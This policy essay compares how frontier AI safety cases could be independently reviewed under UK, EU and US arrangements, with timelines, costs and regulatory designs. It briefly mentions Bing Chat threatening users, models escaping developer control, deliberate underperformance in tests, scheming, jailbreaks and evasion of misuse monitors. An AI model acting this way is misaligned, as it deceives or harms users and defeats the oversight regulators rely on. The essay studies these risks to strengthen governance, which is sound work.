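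The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends making AISI an independent technical body at arm's length from ministers, without regulatory powers. AISI would develop evaluation methods, promote international standards and support outside assessments of developers' safety practices, a task close to reviewing safety cases.

There are two good reasons to keep the roles apart. Companies currently show AISI unreleased models because they want its help finding faults, and engineers may say less to an organisation that can punish their employer. A legal right to documents would only partly make up for that. Combining the roles would also make it harder for outsiders to tell scientific findings from decisions about risk, a drawback France accepted when it merged its nuclear experts into the regulator.

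The arm's-length proposal would also fix the weakness in the Commons committee's plan, because AISI's scientists would no longer work in a minister's department. Parliament could combine the two proposals by making AISI independent, leaving the decision to a separate regulator, and giving that regulator enough technical staff to question AISI's advice.

Some politicians don't want a new regulator. In June 2026 a former minister, who also praised AISI, told the House of Lords that existing regulators should apply a set of AI principles in their own fields, with attention to growth and innovation (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 4th June 2026*, 2026). This approach works for an AI product that clearly falls under one regulator, such as a medical device, but less well for a general-purpose model. After the hacking incidents of summer 2026, Britain's data protection regulator told Reuters that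 it was monitoring developments and was in regular contact with OpenAI and Anthropic. It can examine how a company handles personal data, but it isn't equipped to decide whether a model could escape its developer's control.

British ministers have consistently said that AISI's testing will be broad. In February 2025 one told Parliament that it would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed", according to Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025). Safety case review is harder to extend to all models. Anyone can test a model that its developer has published for download, but a foreign developer with no obligation to Britain may never write a safety case for AISI to review.

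### Washington's auditors and testers

Two US federal arrangements might lead to outside review, and both depend on companies' consent. In August 2026 the White House invited leading developers to discuss new safeguards, hoping to convince them to submit their systems for security tests. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026).

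None of those three commitments calls for scientific review of a safety argument. An auditor of internal controls could catch a developer that skipped a promised test, but probably not the weaknesses that METR found in Anthropic's staff survey. Because the accord isn't enforceable, a company could ignore audit findings it disliked without breaking any law.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a federal office for AI testing and standards within the Department of Commerce. Like AISI, it tests models by agreement with developers. It has technical staff but no power to approve or refuse a model. According to Mint, it receives $10 million a year, a small fraction of AISI's budget. CAISI could review safety cases if Congress or the companies asked it to, but an office this small could not do many reviews as deep as METR's latest while also testing models.

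Some Americans who want more scrutiny still oppose a federal licensing body. One is Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he argues that frontier AI poses too wide a range of risks for any single body to grasp. He also fears that industry or its opponents would pressure the licensing body, and that it would concentrate too much power over a basic technology. He would leave much of the work of verifying safety claims to the private sector.

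These are serious objections to giving one office the power to decide, but weaker ones to scientific review. An advisory body can choose different specialists for each question, as the FDA does with its committees for different fields of medicine, and it has no power to refuse anything. Private verifiers also come under pressure, especially if the developer chooses and pays them.

### What the states require

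California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and state how much outside evaluators were involved. For models they use internally, they must send summaries of the risks to the state's emergency office. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, such as a company's failure to follow its own framework.

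The law gives outsiders more to read and penalizes false statements about catastrophic risk. But it doesn't require anyone independent to review a developer's safety argument or a state official to approve a model. An earlier draft would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but only to check whether developers had followed their own safety policies.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers. The bill legislators passed in June 2025 also prohibited releasing any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul and the legislature dropped that prohibition from the final text. Enforcing it would have required someone to judge whether a developer's safety argument was good enough, which neither state's law now requires.

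A 2025 Illinois bill, HB 3506, would have required developers to hire a third-party auditor every year to report on whether they had complied with their own safety protocols. As in California's earlier draft, a company with a weak protocol could have passed by following it.

Under the original 2025 version of California's SB 813, the attorney general would have approved private organisations to certify AI developers, and certified companies would have had some protection in lawsuits. El Cronista's *UN* describes SB 813 as a law and reports that its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, defended it at a conference in September 2026. Under such a scheme, the standards that the state approves determine whether a certifier must test the developer's reasoning or merely confirm that certain procedures exist.

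### The arrangements side by side

The Commons committee's plan is the only proposal in this table. The others exist already, although New York's law is not yet in force.

| Arrangement | Who reviews, and what | Who decides on release | Legal force | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Outside evaluators test the model; the AI Office receives the safety argument | The developer, but the AI Office can intervene | Voluntary code, backed by binding duties in the AI Act | Developers publish summaries where this helps to manage the risk |
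| EU scientific panel | Up to three members can read confidential documents; the whole panel can vote on an alert | The developer, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | The AI Office must consider an alert within two weeks but may close it | Opinions, apart from confidential material; no express rule for alerts |
| UK AISI today | AISI tests models by agreement | The developer | None | Limited by non-disclosure agreements |
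| Commons committee's plan | AISI supplies evidence; independent evaluators verify safety claims | The developer, within limits set by ministers and enforced by a regulator | The regulator could delay or forbid a release | The public should know who sets the limits and on what evidence |
| White House accord | An external auditor; internal controls | The developer | None | No public duty announced |
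| US CAISI | CAISI tests models by agreement | The developer | None | CAISI publishes some evaluations |
| California's SB 53 | No compulsory outside review | The developer | Penalties for breaking the law, but no licensing | Frameworks and summaries of risk assessments |
| New York's RAISE Act | No compulsory outside review | The developer | Penalties for breaking the law, but no licensing | Similar to California |

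## Should a regulator have to wait for scientific review before it acts?

A law could bar a regulator from approving the release of a new frontier model until independent scientists had published an opinion on its safety case. No regulator in the EU, Britain or the United States yet has the power to approve releases, so the law would have to create that too. The case for compulsory review before approval is good, but a regulator that has to restrict a dangerous model quickly shouldn't have to wait for a review.

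### Why make review compulsory?

Developers know much more about their models than regulators do, and a disclosure law only partly closes the gap. Buhl and colleagues point out that developers learn things earlier, and that some of what their engineers know is hard to convey even when the law requires them to share it. Regulators have also had trouble getting access to models. By May 2026 the European Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model and still couldn't say whether it would get access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission can now demand documents, but someone still has to know which ones to request and what they leave out.

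Developers also have reasons to think well of their own systems and to say little when something goes wrong. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) notes that Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023 and that Microsoft never published a report on the incidents. It also quotes legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a possible design fault could count against them in court. A company that follows such advice will have few written records of possible faults. Under compulsory review, a developer couldn't release its model without a written argument.

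The best argument for reviewing first is that some releases are permanent. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, although it can't undo harm the model has already done. But it can't take back a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, once it has published them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists stronger safeguards for "irreversible release" among the gaps in British policy.

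Voluntary review can also stop at any time. Britain's AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release but didn't get to test Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which came out on 1 September 2026. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked both companies not to share their newest models with AISI until American officials had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

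### Would every release have to wait for months?

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a review in which a single round of comments took about four person-months of work, spread over three months. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks apart. At that pace, a developer could release four more models while reviewers were working on the first.

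The reviewers took three months working about one day a week, so six people working full time could do the same work in about three weeks. But that would still be only one round of review, with no time for the developer to reply, and METR's deepest review of Anthropic took about eleven weeks.

Waiting for review delays a model's benefits. Ball wants frontier AI to spread rapidly through the economy, and a model that could help companies fix security holes cannot help them until it is released. Suppose a model would bring benefits of $1 billion a year, or about $19 million a week, and has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of harm. If review would catch one dangerous model in five, it would prevent an average of $100 million of harm (0.2 × 0.005 × $100 billion). That justifies a four-week wait, which costs $77 million, but not a twelve-week wait, which costs $231 million. If the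 harm would be $1,000 billion, even a twelve-week wait would be justified. Nobody knows how many dangerous models a review would catch, so the calculation only shows how important it is to keep the wait short.

### A review that starts during training

Reviewers can shorten the wait by starting before the model is finished. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) outlines a sequence in which a developer submits a risk assessment before training, evaluators test the model during and after training, and a regulator then decides whether it can be released.

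The DeepMind review suggests that much of the work could happen early. Nobody needed Gemini's test scores to notice that DeepMind hadn't defined severe harm, or to question its assumption about stealth. For a model that takes 16 weeks to train, a staged review might run as follows:

| When | What the developer supplies | What the reviewers do |
|---|---|---|
| The four weeks before training | A definition of severe harm, a list of ways the model could cause it, and a sketch of the argument and tests | Return the plan if anything is missing, and look for dangers it overlooks |
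| Weeks 1–12 | A description of the planned tools, memory and oversight | Test the claims that don't depend on the finished model |
| Weeks 13–16 | Results from unfinished versions | Rerun some tests and check that they would detect a dangerous ability |
| Weeks 17–19 | Final results and a list of everything that has changed | Reopen the affected claims and publish an opinion |
| Week 20 | Nothing, unless the regulator has questions | Answer the regulator's questions while it decides |

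The model would wait four weeks after training, and some of that time would overlap with the developer's own final tests. The American government is already considering a wait of similar length. Under Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, officials were to develop a framework giving them access to models for up to thirty days before release, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). A deadline would have to bind both sides, so the countdown should pause while the reviewers wait for an answer from the developer.

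After release, the reviewers would reopen only the claims that a change affects. Suppose the developer adds long-term memory to a model that has already passed review. The finding that the model knows too little virology to be dangerous probably still holds, but the finding that it doesn't understand its own situation may not, because the memory could supply the missing facts. Reviewers would have to reopen that finding and any claim that relies on it. If this affects 12 of the 40 claims in a safety case, and a full review takes about 80 person-days, the new review would take about 24, which six reviewers could finish in four days.

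This approach gives the developer a reason to describe each change as narrowly as possible. The reviewers should therefore recheck a few of the claims the developer lists as unaffected. Small changes also add up, so the whole case needs a new review from time to time. It also needs one when something unexpected happens. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a new "jailbreak", a trick that gets users past a model's safeguards.

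Reviewers who join early may become attached to an argument they have spent months improving, so at least two people who haven't seen the case before should read the final version. The final review must also remain thorough because some dangerous abilities become apparent only after training. The DeepMind reviewers left to future work whether reviews could go faster or begin earlier, so the proposed timetable is untested.

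### Are there enough reviewers?

Most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that make them. Hatheway (2026) writes in the opinion article *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Private owners also hold nearly 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Academics often need a company's computers for their research, which influences the questions they ask.

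The number of reviewers required is fairly small. A developer that released a model every three weeks would make about 17 releases a year. If each review took four person-months, six full-time reviewers could keep up, and 30 could cover five such developers. A second round of review would double those numbers, while reviewing only the changed claims would reduce them. Even at $500,000 each, including overheads, 30 reviewers would cost $15 million a year, which governments can afford. It would be harder to recruit 30 people who know enough and don't depend on a developer.

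Not all reviewers have to be AI researchers. DeepMind's reviewers included safety engineers, and some of the team had never worked on a safety case. An engineer from the nuclear industry can ask what happens when a safeguard fails without knowing how to train a model.

Developers could also second staff to the review body for a year or two. The body would gain people who know how current models work, but a secondee who plans to return has a reason to be lenient with their employer, and perhaps harsh with its rivals. Secondees could help design tests and explain methods, while others judge particular companies.

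Countries could share a panel that reviews each safety case once, and each regulator could apply its own risk tolerance to the findings. Developers would then answer one set of questions instead of a separate set from each regulator. But if the US government did ask companies to withhold new models from a British institute, a shared panel might also have to wait for access. The panel would need a legal right of access in the countries where the developers are based.

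Buhl and colleagues suggest paying unusually high public salaries to attract people from industry. Public money could also buy reviewers their own computing power, so they could rerun tests without borrowing the developer's machines.

A good review body would take time to build. Buhl and colleagues propose provisional bodies that begin by giving feedback and later gain decision-making powers. The gradual start makes sense, but reviewing and deciding are better kept separate. A government could instead begin by requiring review of models whose weights a developer wants to publish, then extend the requirement to other models as the body gains experience.

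### Who is really deciding?

A regulator that receives a scientific opinion may use it to avoid responsibility for its own decision, as the European Commission in effect did when it allowed the sale of lead pigments. There is also the opposite risk that officials don't understand the safety case well enough to disagree with their advisers, in which case the advisers make the decision even if the law gives it to the regulator.

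Two members of the DeepMind review team have since worked on a way to check this. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues argued that a good safety case is weaker evidence than it used to be that its writers understood the system, because teams now work under more time pressure and use AI to write documents, which may read well without anyone understanding them.

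Under their method, the decision-maker claims in writing to understand four things well enough to decide:

- the safety argument;
- the system and its surroundings;
- the decision, including what follows if it is wrong;
- why this is the right decision to be considering, given the alternatives.

The decision-maker doesn't have to master every detail. They can understand a part well enough to reconstruct and defend it, or they can rely on someone else, as long as they know what the part contributes to the argument and can explain why that person deserves their trust. Barrett and colleagues call the second option "warranted deference".

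The decision-maker also keeps a register of what they don't understand and notes whether the decision depends on it. A regulator's register for a new model might include these entries:

| Item | How well does the regulator understand it? | Does the decision depend on understanding it? | What should the regulator do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the virology test works | Only its role in the argument | No, only the result matters | Record the gap and move on |
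| Whether the model deliberately underperformed | Partly | Yes | Learn more, explain why the reviewers' view deserves trust, or refuse to decide |
| How much risk the approval accepts | Partly | Yes | Learn more before deciding |

The regulator can't defer to scientists on the last item, which is a value judgement.

Barrett and colleagues also devised tests of understanding. In one, an expert plants an error in the safety case and sees whether the decision-maker finds it. In another, the decision-maker writes down a prediction of how a simulated attack on the system will turn out before the result arrives. An expert may also propose a change, such as halving the capacity of the human overseers, and ask the decision-maker which claims would weaken. The decision-maker also has to explain the system to a colleague without notes, and passes only if the colleague can repeat the main points correctly.

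These tests would suit a regulator well. An official who can't say what would follow if the monitoring system missed twice as many attacks has no good basis for overruling the reviewers or agreeing with them.

The evidence for the method is thin so far. A small team spent 12 weeks playing roles at an imaginary robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. The exercise convinced them that they couldn't justify deploying the agent as first planned, so they replaced that decision with a smaller one, whether to keep investing in safeguards. The decision depended on a claim about how well the oversight controls performed, but the participant who worked on the safety argument admitted to knowing only the claim's role. Nobody took the tests, and the trial didn't involve a regulator.

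Barrett and colleagues also do not say how long a chain of deference can be. A chief executive may trust a technology chief, who trusts a head of research, who trusts the safety engineers. A minister would be at the end of a similar chain. Publishing the register with each decision would at least let outsiders see where the minister relied on someone else, and why.

### When is a call for evidence an excuse?

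Casper and colleagues quote three warnings against hasty regulation that are hard to tell apart, and ask readers to guess who gave them. One is from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, another is from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and the third is from members of Congress who opposed a California AI bill in 2024. Casper and colleagues also report that five of the 17 people who wrote a prominent call for evidence-based AI policy had industry ties that the article didn't disclose.

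The resemblance doesn't prove that the warning about AI was wrong, since an honest sceptic and a lobbyist can ask for the same study. Casper and colleagues call evidence indispensable, but object to demanding so much of it that nobody acts, especially while the companies concerned control much of the research. A system with a clean record can also be unsafe. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

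They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how developers do it. They concede that limited evidence can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone a substantive limit. But they argue that it is a reason to act sooner on process rules, such as compulsory incident reports and independent risk assessments, because these rules produce the missing evidence.

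GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a similar "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers may entrench bad rules if they act early and may leave the public exposed if they wait. It presents California's disclosure law as a way to gather evidence for later policy.

Mandatory review of a safety case is a process rule of this kind, but it can still become an excuse for delay, depending on whether the model is in use while the reviewers work.

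### Permission waits, emergency action doesn't

When a developer is waiting for permission to release a model, the model stays unreleased until the review ends, so the developer has a reason to hand over evidence quickly. But if a regulator wants to restrict a model that is already in use, a compulsory review keeps the model available until the review ends, and each further question gives the developer more time.

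An asymmetric rule would reflect this difference. The regulator couldn't give permission until the review was complete, but it could impose an emergency restriction at once and have the scientists review it afterwards. Casper and colleagues don't propose such a rule. Their concession about substantive limits counts against the emergency part, because ordering a company to withdraw a model is a very substantive limit. The best reply is that the order is temporary and does relatively little harm if the alarm is false.

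A four-week suspension of the model worth $19 million a week would cost $77 million. If a suspected fault would cause $10 billion of harm in that time, suspension is worthwhile when the chance that the fault is real exceeds 0.77 per cent, so the regulator can act on a suspicion that is probably wrong. If the fault would cause only a $100 million outage, the chance would have to exceed 77 per cent, and the regulator should investigate further before it acts.

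A government could easily abuse this power. De Mooy reports that an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days in the summer of 2026, while the American government was vetting models informally, without published criteria or defined timelines. She accepts that security review before release is reasonable in principle, but she objects to a process based on official discretion and wants published thresholds and time limits.

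An emergency order should state the danger and the evidence for it, and restrict no more than necessary. The regulator should ask the scientists for an opinion the day it issues the order. The order should lapse after perhaps thirty days unless the regulator has considered their opinion and gives reasons for renewing the order. The thirty days should stop running if the developer withholds documents, so that the developer can't end the restriction by stalling.

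The rule on permission needs an exception too. A developer that discovers a flaw in its safeguards should fix it immediately and tell the regulator afterwards, because waiting four weeks for scientists to review the fix would leave users exposed.

Emergency powers do little once a developer has published a model's weights, so a regulator has to provide nearly all the protection when it decides whether to permit release.

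### Four designs for one release

Suppose a developer wants to release a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in software. The developer can't claim that the model lacks dangerous abilities, so it argues that a monitoring system will block misuse. The monitor has done well in tests, but nobody has checked whether the model could teach a user to evade it. The regulator has announced that it will accept at most a one-in-a-thousand annual chance of a cyberattack costing over $1 billion.

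The times below are rough assumptions, measured from the end of training to the decision. The last two designs assume that reviewers began work during training.

| Design | Who decides what | Time | Likelier error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review by the regulator's own staff | Staff assess the evidence and the head of the agency decides on release | 3 weeks | Whichever mistake the agency is under pressure to make |
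| Review on referral | The head decides whether to consult scientists, and then decides on release | 2 weeks without a referral, 6 with one | Approving a dangerous model that looked routine |
| Compulsory advisory review with a duty to give reasons | Scientists assess the evidence; the head decides and answers their opinion in public | 4 weeks | Holding up harmless models |
| Binding scientific limits | The regulator sets the acceptable risk; scientists decide whether the model meets it | 4 weeks, or much longer if evidence is missing | Refusing useful models |

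The regulator's own staff might well notice that nobody has tested evasion, and they could quickly demand the test. But if ministers want the model released, the head of the agency could overrule the staff without outsiders learning that the staff had objected.

With review on referral, the head has to recognise that the claim about the monitor is unusual before any scientist sees it, even though the developer will present it as routine. This design is quick and cheap for models that are routine, but it relies on the regulator to know when it lacks the expertise to judge a case.

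If advisory review were compulsory, the scientists would report that the evidence doesn't show that the risk is below one in a thousand. The regulator's head could still approve the model, perhaps only for vetted security companies, but would have to explain publicly why the missing test didn't matter or why the benefit to defenders justified a greater risk. Harmless models would also have to wait, so the scientists should be able to waive review of minor updates.

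Binding limits, like those for American fisheries, would better protect the public from a regulator that gives in to pressure, because its head couldn't approve the model until it met the limit. But the scientists' assumptions could decide the result, as with catch limits set for very small risks. Suppose there is one serious attack a year, and an attacker who evades the monitor has a one-in-20 chance of causing over $1 billion of damage. If the scientists assume that 1 per cent of attackers evade the monitor, the yearly risk of such damage is one in 2,000. If they assume 10 per cent, it is one in 200. With a limit between those two figures, the model would pass under the first assumption and fail under the second.

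For most new frontier models, compulsory advisory review seems the best of these designs if the regulator has enough skilled staff to understand the opinions it receives. Binding limits might be justified when a developer wants to publish a model's weights, even though scientists would still have to guess, because a regulator that wrongly overruled them could never recall the model.
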